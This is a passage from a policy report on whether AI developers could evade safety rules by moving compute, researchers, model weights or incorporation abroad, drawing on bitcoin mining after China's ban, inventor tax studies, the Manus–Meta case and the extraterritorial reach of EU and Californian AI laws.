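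A developer that wanted to leave the United States and rent elsewhere would find little to rent. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe's AI data centres will total about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026, so a developer that needed 2 gigawatts would have to rent all of them. China's sites are small too. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

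Many of the machines outside the United States also belong to American companies. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A developer that moved its computing to Finland by renting from one of them would still depend on a company that has to obey American law.

### Growth, chips and contracts

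A developer may be able to move most of its computing abroad without shipping any existing chips, because compute is growing so fast. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that world capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If a developer's own capacity grows at that rate, its current machines will make up 30% of its total after one year and 9% after two. By putting all its new capacity abroad, it could have 91% of its computing there within two years.

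This is the most plausible way for compute to leave. The developer could do it through a series of ordinary investment decisions, without announcing a move, and would avoid the $3 billion loss from idle chips. It would need enough sites with power abroad, and the move would take two years. If a rule took effect sooner, most of the developer's machines would still be at home.

But the same growth makes a developer very dependent on its suppliers. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, manufactures almost every leading AI chip, and Nvidia's designs provide more than 60% of the world's AI compute. If a developer left and could no longer buy chips, while its rivals' capacity kept growing 3.3 times a year, it would have 30% as much compute after one year as a rival that started with the same amount, and 9% after two. It could fall behind the frontier even if it kept all its machines. A rich taxpayer who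 emigrates doesn't have this problem, because a fortune in shares doesn't need regular deliveries from the old country. The US government has the power to stop chip deliveries to a developer that leaves (see "Taxes and controls on leaving").

Contracts also make it hard for developers to move their compute. Most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so they could not ship them elsewhere. They rent capacity years in advance. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate of $17 billion per quarter.

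That total overstates how tightly Anthropic is tied to one country, because a developer that left would still have to pay for its capacity but might be able to let another company use it. Suppose a developer has promised to pay $20 billion a year for another five years. If its contract allows it to resell the capacity and other companies will pay 80% of the price, leaving costs it $4 billion a year, or $20 billion in all. If they will pay only 40%, it loses $60 billion. In mid-2026 the developer could probably have resold its capacity at a good price. A Wall Street analyst told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that anyone with the electricity to run a chip would find demand for it, whatever the electricity cost.

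The developer could also keep the capacity and use it for work the rule allowed. If a government banned only new training runs, for example, the developer could keep using its old data centres to answer customers' questions while it trained its next model abroad.

### What happened when China banned bitcoin mining

Bitcoin mining is the clearest example of regulated computing that moved. Miners run machines that guess numbers, and whoever finds a suitable number first earns new bitcoins. The hashrate, the number of guesses all the machines make per second, measures the computing power at work. China, long the largest mining country, banned mining in June 2021.

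Researchers at the University of Cambridge tracked what followed, using location data from mining pools, which are groups of miners that share their earnings. The table combines their figures from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *New data reveals timeline of China's Bitcoin mining exodus* and *Bitcoin mining* (2022), and from Rauchs's *Geographic shift* (2021).

| Share of world hashrate | September 2019 | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
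|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 75.5% | 46% | 0% | 21.1% |
| United States | 4.1% | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 1.4% | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |

China's mining ban reduced the world's hashrate for about six months. The hashrate fell by 38% in June 2021, roughly China's share just before the ban, and reached its lowest point on 27 June, at 57 exahashes (57 billion billion guesses) per second. By 21 December it had risen to 194, close to its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it set a record of 248.

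We can't tell from the recovery how many Chinese machines went abroad. Rauchs infers from a 20% rebound in July and August that miners had redeployed some of them. But American mining was already growing quickly, from 16 exahashes per second in January 2021 to 26 in June, and some of the later growth must have come from machines that had never been in China. China's share had also fallen by almost 30 percentage points before the ban.

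Bitcoin's design encouraged this replacement. In 2021 the network paid out about 900 new bitcoins a day, however many machines were running. If 100 identical machines share that sum, each earns 9 bitcoins a day. If 38 of them stop, each of the other 62 earns 14.5, so it becomes more profitable to switch on another machine anywhere in the world. AI has a weaker version of this effect. If one country's developers stop releasing models, their customers may go to foreign rivals, which can then afford more chips, but those rivals would still have to build a model good enough to sell.

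#### Mining that stayed in China

Much of the mining probably never left China. Reported Chinese activity was zero in July and August 2021, then jumped to 30 exahashes per second in September, or 22% of the world total. The Cambridge researchers doubted that anyone could have built so many hidden sites in a month. They thought it more likely that many miners had kept going all along and disguised their location with virtual private networks, which route internet traffic through other countries. Germany and Ireland had appeared to host substantial mining, but the researchers knew of no significant mines in either.

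China was still the third-largest Bitcoin mining country four years after the ban. TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) estimates that it had 14% of the world's Bitcoin mining capacity, or 145 exahashes per second. That is almost five times the September 2021 figure, though newer machines compute far more hashes with the same electricity. LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* attributes the revival to cheap power and a boom in data centre construction in some provinces.

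As with Sweden's hidden fortunes, a good part of the response to the rule was concealment by people who stayed. A frontier developer would find concealment much harder. Chinese miners were able to hide in small, scattered sites, some of them off the grid, because each mining machine works on its own and needs little more than electricity and an internet connection. The chips in a large training run constantly exchange results, so developers put tens of thousands of them close together on a very fast network. Epoch AI tracks such sites using satellite images and permits. The 86 sites in its database, few enough for a government's inspectors to watch, hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute.

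That difference may shrink. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) suggests that developers may increasingly spread a single training run over several locations, because no one site could supply enough electricity. If they can do this across countries, they can use smaller data centres, which are easier to obtain, power and conceal.

#### Kazakhstan's brief boom

Mining in Kazakhstan peaked in October 2021. Power cuts at the end of the year and a week-long internet shutdown in January then forced the miners who had moved there to suspend work, and the government raised taxes on mining and began to act against unregistered miners. Mining kept growing in the United States, which had a bigger grid and hosting companies with space already available.

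A bitcoin miner can respond to such trouble by loading the machines onto a lorry again, but the same trouble would be a disaster for a frontier developer with a gigawatt site. The case strongly supports premise 4 for cheap, self-contained machines, but a frontier data centre is much more like a power station than a container of mining machines.

### Why companies already build abroad

American companies build AI data centres abroad mainly to get electricity, funding and quick permits, and to be near customers. Brookings notes that Gulf states have also used their sovereign wealth funds to take stakes in AI infrastructure, which helps draw projects to the region.

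Data centres that run models for users are better placed near those users, because replies arrive sooner. Training can happen almost anywhere with enough power. A new data centre in Frankfurt or Mumbai may therefore only serve local customers, and does not by itself show that training is leaving the United States. New training sites are better evidence of flight from safety rules.

American states and cities also offer subsidies. The Belfer Center's *Project on Grid Integration* describes their discounted electricity and tax incentives, and most states exempt data centre equipment from sales tax. Chips make up most of a data centre's cost and are priced about the same everywhere, so a foreign government has to offer a very large subsidy to change where a company builds. Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise governments to focus on faster approvals instead.

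#### The votes of November 2026

Local opposition has become one of the main threats to building data centers in the United States. People near proposed sites object to how much electricity and water the centers use and how few jobs they create. By August 2026 some counties had moratoriums in force, and bipartisan bills to impose them statewide were advancing in several states, according to Brookings.

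On 3 November 2026, voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

A month later, it is too early to know where the affected projects will go. Most will probably go to another American county, since the United States has thousands and is one of the fastest places in the world to build. Carnegie's 24-month estimate already assumes a friendly state such as Texas. But if opposition spread until a typical American project took a year longer, the United States would drop from second to fifth in Carnegie's ranking, behind the Emirates, Finland, India and Canada.

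Planning disputes could push more compute abroad than a disclosure law would, because they delay new data centres and a disclosure law doesn't. Once a developer has large sites in other countries, it can quickly shift training to them if its own government later adopts a strict safety rule.

### Using machines in another country

Engineers do not need to be near the machines they use. They can send their code and data to a data centre in another country, then start and monitor the training run from their own desks. Somebody has to replace broken parts on site, but that person can work for the data centre's owner and does not need to know anything about the model.

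US controls restrict the export of the most advanced chips to China, so some Chinese companies rent computing time on such chips in other countries while their researchers stay in China. As the policy researcher Lennart Heim points out in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a chip, unlike a missile, is useful to someone who can only reach it remotely.

The case is much better evidence of what is technically possible than of whether companies can evade regulation. American rules have generally permitted Chinese customers to rent computing power outside China, according to Epoch AI, so these companies mostly did not have to evade a government that was trying to stop them. Their suppliers or hosts could also refuse to serve them at any time.

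A developer that rents computing power abroad has to trust the host country almost as much as one that moves there. Brookings warns that foreign governments may have legal powers to make a data centre hand over data or change how it operates.

Moving compute within a group of countries that share rules is easier and more common. The think tank interface reports that the French developer Mistral committed €1.2 billion to an AI cluster in Sweden, attracted by relatively cheap, low-carbon electricity. Mistral did not have to become a Swedish company, and the EU's AI Act applies in both countries. California's developers can also use compute elsewhere without relocating. OpenAI uses the Abilene site in Texas, so a Californian rule that covered only machines in California would miss much of its computing.

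Premise 4 is therefore partly right about machines. Existing data centres are far less mobile than rich taxpayers, but a developer with time and a supply of chips can do its next round of training in another country. Belrose predicted that illegal labs would do this under a pause.

Legislatures can account for the mobility of compute when they choose a connecting factor, the fact that brings a developer under their law. Suppose a rule covers "anyone who trains a model in country A", and a developer's engineers sit in A while its machines run in B. The developer will argue that the training takes place in B. If the law instead covers anyone who directs a training run from A, wherever the machines are, the developer would have to move its engineers as well to escape it.

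## How far staff, model weights and companies can move

To escape a rule that covers whoever directs a training run, a developer has to move its people and models as well as its machines. It also needs a company in the new country that can sign contracts and pay salaries.

### How inventors and scientists respond to taxes

Economists can track inventors' moves because patents record where they live. In *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors*, Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva (2016) used American and European patent records to follow inventors in eight rich countries since 1977, concentrating on "superstars", the most successful 1%. When a country changed its top rate of income tax, they compared the moves of superstars with those of less successful inventors, who are less likely to earn enough to pay that rate. A recession or a new research programme would affect both groups,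 so a difference between them probably comes from the tax.

When the share of income that superstar inventors kept after tax in a country rose by one percent, the number of them working there rose by about 0.03 percent among those native to the country and about 1 percent among foreigners.

Suppose a country has 1,000 home-grown superstars and 200 foreign ones, and raises its top tax rate from 40% to 46%. The superstars now keep 54 cents of each dollar taxed at that rate instead of 60, which is 10% less. The country loses 3 of the home-grown superstars (0.3%) and 20 of the foreign ones (10%).

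Jakobsen and colleagues estimated that a 1% wealth tax, which takes about 24% of the income from wealth, causes a long-run loss of 1.77% among wealthy Swedes. That is an elasticity of roughly 0.07 (1.77 ÷ 24), so home-grown inventors were slightly less responsive than wealthy Swedes, and foreign inventors were more than ten times as responsive. The very rich Norwegians who left in 2022 may have reacted more strongly than any of these groups.

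Foreign inventors probably respond so much because they have already left home once. They have fewer relatives nearby, and many compared several countries before moving. They also live mainly on income from work they can do elsewhere, whereas many wealthy Swedes were near or past retirement.

Akcigit and colleagues found that inventors at multinational companies were more likely to take advantage of tax differences, presumably because their employer could transfer them to another office. But inventors responded less to a country's taxes if their company did a large share of its research there. Frontier developers have offices in several countries, which makes transfers easy, but OpenAI and Anthropic do much of their research in San Francisco.

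Moves within the United States are easier, as they are for the wealthy. In *The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners*, Moretti and Wilson (2015) compared how many "star scientists", people with unusually many patents, moved between each pair of states before and after a tax change. Local technology companies had not been doing unusually well or badly in the years before these changes, so an economic boom or slump is less likely to explain the moves.

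An early version of the study, based on all US patents filed between 1976 and 2010, put the long-run elasticity at 1.6 for personal income tax and 2.3 for corporate tax. These figures describe the number of moves, so they can't be compared directly with the elasticities for the number of residents. If 200 star scientists a year move from state A to state B, and B cuts its income tax so that people there keep 5% more of their pay, an elasticity of 1.6 means the number of moves eventually rises by 8%, to 216 a year. Moretti and Wilson found only a small effect in the short run.

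A state can tax only part of the profit of a company that operates in several states. Some states set that share partly by the company's local payroll, and others only by its local sales. Suppose a company makes $100 million in profit and has 60% of its payroll and 10% of its sales in state A. If A uses only payroll, it taxes $60 million, and the company can avoid this by moving its laboratory. If A uses only sales, it taxes $10 million wherever the laboratory is. Moretti and Wilson found that corporate tax had no effect on where star scientists worked in states that used only sales. A safety rule based on local sales would similarly give an AI developer no reason to move its researchers.

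Both studies measure responses to taxes, not safety regulation, and responses to the two could differ a lot. An income tax reduces a researcher's own pay, whereas a disclosure law costs the employer some money and barely affects the researcher, so the tax studies probably overstate how many researchers would leave because of a disclosure law. A ban on training frontier models, however, would make a researcher's main work illegal, which no income tax in these studies came close to doing.

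### What researchers lose by leaving a cluster

*The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (Moretti, 2021) finds that the ten largest computer science clusters, each a group of people working in the field in the same city, contain 69% of all American inventors in that field. For semiconductors, the figure is 77%.

Companies clustered in San Francisco pay high rents and salaries, and they lose staff to nearby competitors. They presumably stay because being close together also benefits them, and Moretti tried to measure that benefit by following 109,846 inventors over time. When inventors moved to a city with a large cluster in their field, they produced more and better patents.

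Moretti also used companies with laboratories in several cities to check that the most promising inventors weren't just moving to places that were about to do well, and got similar results. The 2019 version of the study found that a 10% larger cluster increased patents per top inventor by 0.66%, according to Route Fifty's *Why U.S. Tech Inventors Are So Highly Clustered* (2019).

That sounds small, but clusters differ enormously in size. As a formula,

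output after the move ÷ output before = (size of new cluster ÷ size of old cluster)^0.066.

If a developer moved to a city with half as many people in its field, each researcher would produce about 4% less. In a city with a tenth as many, each would produce about 14% less, so a developer with 1,000 researchers would need to hire roughly 160 more to do the same work. If each new hire cost $1 million a year, the move would cost $160 million a year. Few disclosure rules would be worth avoiding at that price, but a developer might well pay it to escape a ban on training.

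The calculation is rough because patents are a poor measure of AI research, much of which developers keep secret, and the formula may not hold for such large differences in size. A developer that moved with all its staff would also make the new city's cluster bigger. But it would leave behind people outside the company, such as researchers it might hire from rivals and specialists at its suppliers.

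Clusters also give governments a reason to worry about companies leaving. Route Fifty reports an estimate that Microsoft's presence raises the productivity of other computer scientists in Seattle's cluster by more than 8%. If a frontier developer has a similar effect on San Francisco, its departure would harm the companies that stayed, and the state would lose more than the developer's own jobs and taxes.

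Departures that scattered researchers across many cities would also slow AI progress. Moretti calculated that if American inventors in each field were spread evenly over all cities, the country would produce 11% fewer patents a year. People who want AI to progress as fast as possible would see a slowdown as a harm, but people who support a pause might welcome it.

### Where AI researchers work

The United States employs more leading AI researchers than it educates. The Global AI Talent Tracker, by the think tank MacroPolo, covers researchers whose papers were accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, the field's main conference. About 42% worked in the United States, but only 18% had taken their first degree there. For China, the figures were about 28% and 47%. These figures are four years old and include many academics, so they may not describe the staff of frontier developers today.

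If those companies also rely heavily on immigrants, a large part of their staff belongs to the group that moved most readily in the study by Akcigit and colleagues. That would support premise 4, on the mobility of AI developers. The companies' American employees are probably much harder to move abroad.

Pay is one reason for AI researchers to move. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered a few of them packages worth more than $100 million. But someone who leaves OpenAI in San Francisco for Meta in Menlo Park can do so without moving house, so companies can compete fiercely for staff without changing the number of researchers in the country.

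In September 2025 the US government announced a $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas, which many technology companies use to hire foreign engineers. The fee could easily matter more to a young foreign researcher choosing between San Francisco and London than whether the employer has to publish a safety framework. Researchers who want to train frontier models also have to work for one of the few companies with enough chips, and most of those chips are in the United States.

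Belrose predicted that the researchers who joined foreign labs under a pause would be those who cared least about safety. The studies of inventors can't test that, because patents contain no information about attitudes to risk. Even a few departing researchers could do a lot of harm if they were both unusually able and unusually careless.

### Why a copied model is not enough

Model weights are by far the easiest asset to move. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send it abroad in 27 minutes. A data centre, by comparison, takes about two years to build.

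Copying model weights to another country also leaves the original in place. A rich person who emigrates with a fortune takes it out of the old country, but a developer can keep running a model at home while another company runs the same model abroad.

But the file is of limited use on its own. A developer needs many chips to run the model for millions of customers. To build the next model, it needs even more chips, along with its training data, its software and people who know how to use them. Redwood Research doubts that employees could remember enough to compete with companies that had stayed in the United States.

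A copy of a model's weights doesn't improve, while rivals keep training new models. A company cut off from new chips could make money from an old model for a while, but it would soon fall behind the frontier.

If the company took the weights against a government's orders, it might also have to hide them (see "Taxes and controls on leaving"). Redwood Research points out that a very capable model appearing without a large training run would attract suspicion. That makes it hard to earn much from openly using a stolen or smuggled model.

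For safety, though, it may not matter whether the company keeps up. If a government bans a model because it helps people design biological weapons, a copy abroad can give the same help five years later, even if customers consider it out of date. The ease of copying is therefore a strong argument that governments can't rely on controlling a dangerous model after it exists, although it is only weak evidence that frontier companies will move their business. A rule that stops the training run beforehand avoids the copying problem because the model is never created.

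### Manus and its sale to Meta

Moving a company means moving most of these things together. Redwood Research thinks a frontier developer could not do this in secret, since hundreds or thousands of employees would have to coordinate. The developer would also struggle to pay them, because if the US government cut it off from American banks, every foreign bank that wanted to keep doing business in the United States would have reason to refuse it too.

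Smaller companies can move more easily. Manus, founded in Beijing, became famous in early 2025 for an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as coding and market research. That July it closed its Chinese offices and moved to Singapore, where its parent company reincorporated. Crellin (2026), in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*, notes that Manus ran its agent on Western AI models instead of building its own. It therefore had no large training site to leave behind.

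Manus had reasons to escape both American and Chinese rules, but none of the reported reasons involved safety rules. American rules largely bar investment in Chinese AI companies, and the US Treasury was reportedly investigating an investment in Manus by the Californian firm Benchmark. Gordon (2026), in *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal shows how far*, adds that a Singaporean company could more easily get advanced Nvidia chips. Chinese rules also limited how AI startups could transfer money and intellectual property abroad.

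The move seemed to have worked when Meta announced in December 2025 that it would buy Manus for about $2 billion. Beijing then began a review. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that regulators had told Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and chief scientist, Ji Yichao, not to leave China during the review (Davies, 2026, *China bans Manus founders from leaving country after Meta acquires AI startup*). China's foreign ministry said it had no information about this (Caixin Global, 2026, *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban Involving Manus*).

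On 27 April China's economic planning agency prohibited the sale and told the companies to undo it. By then Manus employees had joined Meta's AI team, and the earlier investors had received their money. Kenneth Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, explains in *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026) that Chinese regulators look at the substance of a business more than at where its holding company is registered. Chinese engineers had developed much of Manus's technology in China, and its founders still had close ties there. Zhou concludes that moving the parent company, cutting the Chinese workforce and transferring technology abroad do not reliably put a company beyond review.

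Meta complied but maintained that the purchase had been legal. In June the original investors were planning to buy Manus back for $2 billion, and the company was considering a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). Three of those investors, Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG, took part in the buyback. Manus resumed independent operations under its founders on 1 September, as Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026) reports. Singapore did not try to protect Meta's purchase. Its government said that nobody had broken local law and that it respected other countries' security concerns.

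China undid the sale of Manus even though the company had moved its registration, its offices and many of its staff to Singapore. But China did not stop the move itself, and Manus operated from Singapore for months before the sale prompted Beijing to intervene. Gordon suggests that Chinese founders will learn to start their companies abroad, which would leave Beijing with even less control.

The case also led Beijing to pay more attention to people. Since early 2026, some leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed permission to leave China. According to *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese report on Bloomberg's findings, the government extended this requirement in September to the spouses and children of some executives, even for short trips. New regulations in force since 15 September also let officials stop citizens from leaving for breaking technology export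 rules in a way that could harm China's security.

Controls like these may drive out the people they do not yet cover. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), another account of Bloomberg's report, describes ambitious specialists as having to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers. Rich Norwegians faced a similar choice in 2022, when they could still leave on favourable terms.

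### The invitations to Anthropic

Anthropic had a much better reason than most developers to consider leaving the United States. In early 2026 it refused to let the Defense Department use its models for "all lawful purposes", because it wanted to rule out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 4 March the department formally named Anthropic a supply chain risk, which Rosen (2026), of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, calls unprecedented for an American company. Anthropic won a court order blocking the designation, and the government appealed.

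British officials saw an opportunity to expand Anthropic's presence in the country and drew up proposals ranging from a larger London office to a second stock market listing there, according to City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash*. They planned to present these to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in late May. AI News describes the offer as a signal that Britain regarded Anthropic's ethical limits as an asset. The company already had about 200 employees in the country.

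Anthropic expanded in London in April. Shehadi (2026), in *Anthropic expands in London as it looks beyond Pentagon dispute*, reports that the expansion could be a "political signal" to the United States. It came before Amodei's planned visit, so the British proposals may have had little to do with it. Anthropic kept its headquarters in San Francisco, but a bigger office abroad makes a later move easier because the company can transfer staff to a place where it already has managers, desks and a local entity that can employ them.

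Austria's invitation to Anthropic followed a different dispute. In June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, citing national security. Anthropic couldn't sort users of a shared online service by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone outside the United States. Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, then wrote to the European Commission to propose bringing Anthropic to the EU. *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the offer of "legal certainty, market access, capital and a set of values".

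The United States lifted the restriction within weeks, which removed the immediate reason for the proposal, and Anthropic did not move to the EU. A few weeks is far too short to show how a developer would respond to a permanent restriction, but Anthropic did obey a sudden and very costly federal order.

Pröll did not offer to exempt Anthropic from the AI Act, at least in the published parts of the letter. Toma (2026), in *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*, notes the irony that Europe's predictable laws were now part of its appeal, when people had long expected the act to keep AI companies away. Weak rules do little to help a developer if the government can cut off its customers overnight. A country with stricter rules could therefore attract developers from one with looser rules if it applied its rules more predictably.

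Toma, a business adviser, doubts that predictable laws would be enough. American companies supply about 70% of Europe's cloud computing, and private AI investment is nearly ten times as high in the United States as in the EU. Anthropic would therefore have remained exposed to American restrictions even in Vienna.

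## Rules that apply wherever the developer is based

Many safety rules apply to sales, so a developer that moves its offices, engineers and chips must still follow them when it sells to customers in the place it left. This conflicts with the assumption in premise 5 that a developer escapes a safety rule by leaving, as people normally escape a wealth tax.

### Whom the laws cover

The EU AI Act's *Article 2* covers providers who place general-purpose models on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". It also covers foreign AI systems if people in the EU use their output. A company in Singapore that uses AI to rank job applicants for a firm in Madrid would be covered even if its software never ran in Europe.

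According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer places a model on the EU market when it first makes the model available there, as a download, through a cloud service or inside an app. A developer from outside the EU generally has to appoint a representative in the EU before doing so. If training took more than 10^25 operations, the AI Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties apply even if the developer gives the model away for free.

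The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", without mentioning sales or residence. Read literally, the law covers a company in Buenos Aires that has no Californian customers. A court would probably not apply it that broadly, because an American state needs some connection with a company before it can take it to court. Regular sales to Californians would normally be enough. In 2023 the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a Californian law that bans the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states.

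New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is narrower. It covers only frontier models developed, deployed or operated "in whole or in part in New York state". In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) consider this restriction significant. But a developer that moved abroad and kept its customers in New York would still be deploying its model there, so moving would not free it from the act.

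The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in Congress in September 2025 but not passed, would cover anyone who develops advanced AI "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". That phrase is broad enough to include a developer based abroad who sells to Americans. Such a developer could not deploy a model without taking part in a federal testing programme. The bill defines deploying as giving access "outside the custody of the developer".

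Under the newer MONITOR Act, a foreign developer would probably need approval to offer its model to Americans. The SAFE AI Act's limits on development would be harder to apply abroad. Congress could make foreign developers accept those limits in return for access to American customers, but officials would then have to check what happened in foreign data centres.

### A developer that moves and keeps selling

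A hypothetical developer in San Francisco has yearly revenue of $10 billion, including $2 billion from the EU and $1.5 billion from California. After the cost of serving its customers, it keeps 40% of its revenue, which comes to $800 million a year in the EU and $600 million in California. Complying with the AI Act and Senate Bill 53 costs it $60 million a year.

If the developer moves its staff, models and machines to a country without AI rules but keeps all its customers, European and Californian rules still apply to it. In Europe it must assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and keep a representative. In California it must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model. The move is expensive and saves none of the $60 million.

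To escape the European duties, the developer would have to stop selling in the EU and lose $800 million a year. It could do that without leaving San Francisco. To escape Senate Bill 53, it would have to leave California and also give up its Californian customers. In general, a developer gains by withdrawing from a market only if

yearly cost of complying > yearly profit from that market.

Premise 5 is false for a developer that wants to keep its customers, provided the government can enforce the rule. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide revenue, or $300 million in this example. It might struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets in Europe, but it can also order a model off the EU market. The EU can easily enforce its rules against European businesses that use the model, and most would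 stop paying for a product they could not legally use.

But a sales-based rule controls only what the developer does to serve that market. Suppose the EU bans a model because it could help terrorists design a virus, and the developer loses $800 million a year but keeps selling the model everywhere else. Terrorists could still use the model in another country, and an epidemic that began there could reach Europe within weeks. The ban protects Europeans much better if it leads the developer to change the model for all its customers.

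### When one market's rules spread

Companies sometimes apply one market's rules everywhere because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two. For example, California requires warnings on products that contain certain toxic chemicals, and people in other states often see the same labels. The political scientist David Vogel named this the California effect in 1995. The legal scholar Anu Bradford described five conditions for it in *The Brussels Effect* (2020), and Josephson applied them to AI in *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence*.

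The first is market size, because companies have to prefer complying with the rule to losing the customers. The EU has about 450 million people, and in 2022 only four countries had larger economies than California. But a company's choice depends on how good its other markets are. A developer that makes 20% of its sales in the EU will put up with much more than one that makes 2% there. Bradford also points out that the EU has little leverage over things nobody sells there, such as respect for human rights in North Africa. It likewise has little leverage over a model that a company keeps for itself.

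The government also needs penalties large enough to deter violations and experts who can detect them. The EU's maximum fine could hurt any developer. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the maximum penalty in Senate Bill 53 is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version. At its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. California therefore depends heavily on developers caring about their reputations or about court orders.

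The third condition is strict standards, since a weak rule changes little even if it spreads. Senate Bill 53 mostly requires disclosure. The EU demands more, but Kwon and Casper note that its code of practice lets developers define how much systemic risk is acceptable. Neither the EU nor California requires developers to get a government's permission to train a frontier model, so we can't tell from their experience whether companies would apply a rule that strict worldwide.

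Wealth taxes fail Bradford's fourth condition, inelastic targets, which says that a rule spreads only if companies or people can't avoid it by moving whatever it applies to. A wealth tax applies to the owner, who can move. A rule about training within a country applies to data centres, and developers can build the next ones elsewhere. A rule about selling to a country's customers meets the condition, because customers rarely emigrate to get a different AI model.

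Finally, the product has to be hard to split by market, a condition Bradford calls non-divisibility. Training a frontier model is so expensive that a developer normally trains one and sells it everywhere. A rule about training data would therefore tend to affect customers in every country. Filters and age checks are added after training, and a developer can switch them on for one country alone. Josephson describes a case in between, where a developer could save a copy of a model partway through training, finish training the model with the safety features required for California, and sell a version based on the saved copy elsewhere.

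In 2022, Josephson estimated a chance of about 20% that companies would apply a Californian rule based on computing power outside the state. Companies could save an earlier copy of a model, and the public seemed to have little interest in regulating large models. The estimate was about 80% for rules on personal data in training and for rules like those the EU was then planning. Three years later California did regulate models by computing power, so the doubt about political will was wrong. But companies could still split the product by using an earlier copy outside the state.

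A company may also withdraw from a market if it cannot make a separate version of its product for that market. The developer in the example earns $3.2 billion a year outside the EU. It could lose some of that if a European rule required a change that it could only make for everyone and that some customers elsewhere disliked.

| Profit lost outside the EU because of the change | Cost of complying | Cost of leaving the EU | Cheaper choice |
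|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $320 million | $800 million | Comply everywhere |
| 30% | $960 million | $800 million | Leave the EU |

Companies are thus likely to adopt a cheap rule worldwide. A very expensive one may cost Europeans the product without making anyone else safer.

### Comply, evade or withdraw

Companies and governments respond to each other's decisions. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe this as a game with the following steps:

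1. The government decides whether to regulate.
2. If it does, each company complies or evades the rule.
3. If a company evades, the government either tolerates this or steps up enforcement, for example by extending the law to foreign conduct that has effects at home.
4. The company may then withdraw from the market.

The game can end in four ways: there is no regulation, companies comply, some companies evade the rule while continuing to sell, or companies withdraw from the market. Lancieri and colleagues' examples of withdrawal include Google, which pulled out of China rather than comply with its censorship laws.

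If developers move abroad to avoid a government's rules on training within its borders, the government can respond by regulating sales there too. The prediction that developers will escape regulation assumes that it won't. The government might still decide against regulating sales if enforcement costs too much or the industry has too much influence. Lancieri and colleagues believe, for instance, that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator and so prevented it from enforcing EU law.

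According to a 2025 paper, European AI rules are unlikely to become a world standard soon. Governments increasingly treat AI as a matter of national security and industrial policy, so the paper predicts that each will insist on its own rules in the areas it cares about most. It also warns that light regulation in the United States might attract companies from stricter countries.

#### Products withheld from Europe

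Companies have threatened to leave Europe far more often than they have left (see "Why wealth taxes were repealed, and what threats to leave achieved"), but some have withheld products. Lancieri and colleagues mention that Meta and Apple delayed or avoided launching their latest AI models in the EU because of legal uncertainty. Apple's AI features reached European iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after they reached American ones.

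These cases are only weak evidence about safety rules. Apple blamed an EU competition law that applies to large digital platforms, and Meta's main complaint was about privacy law. Both kept selling their other products in Europe. Withholding one product costs much less than leaving a market, and a company can reverse the decision once it understands the law better or the regulator gives way.

Meta also refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. In July 2025 its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta stayed in the EU market, where the act still applies to it. According to the European Commission, a developer that does not follow the code has to show by other adequate means that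 it complies with the act.

#### Anthropic's watermark

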